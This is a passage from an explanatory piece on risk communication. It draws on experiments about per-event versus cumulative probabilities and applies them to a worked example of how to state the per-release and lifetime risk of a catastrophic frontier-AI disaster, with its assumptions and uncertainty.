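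Giving both figures can also make the total seem smaller. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) describes 13 experiments by Karmarkar and Kupor in which people who were told the total chance of a harm judged it less likely if they were also told the small chance of each way it could happen. For example, a 58% chance of infection from a flea bite seems lower beside a list that gives 10% for one kind of flea and 8% for another. The experiments involved different routes to one harm rather than repeated exposures, so the effect may not fully apply to repeated AI releases.

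Giving both figures is still better, because leaving one out lets the writer decide how worried the reader should be. The longer period should match a real decision. Thirty years is reasonable for a flood because many mortgages last that long, but no homeowner needs to plan for 200 years.

### One AI risk in three forms

For AI, a statement with all the figures might be: "Each new frontier model has a 0.0033% chance of causing a disaster that kills more than 50 people. At 30 models a year, the chance of at least one such disaster is 0.1% a year and 7.7% over an 80-year life." The 0.0033% is about 1 in 29,900, the highest risk per release that keeps the total risk over ten years to 1%.

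The statement assumes that companies release 30 models every year for 80 years, that each release carries the same risk if no disaster has happened before, and that older models add no risk. If companies stopped releasing models after ten years, the lifetime risk would be 1%. The risk estimate for each release is also uncertain. If it could be ten times too high or too low, the lifetime risk could be anywhere from 0.8% to 55%, and an honest statement would include that range.

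This wording is only an illustration. The experiments were about floods, car trips and other familiar dangers. People may react differently to AI, where the risk per release is judged rather than measured. In most of the experiments, people said how they would protect themselves, but nobody can buy personal protection against a catastrophe that affects everyone. The closest parallel is the question about a seat-belt law, because people were judging a rule for the whole public.

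Slovic and colleagues thought drivers and safety officials often frustrated each other because drivers considered one trip and officials considered everyone's trips. An AI developer deciding about one model and a regulator responsible for all of them could disagree for the same reason, even if both accept the 0.0033% figure.
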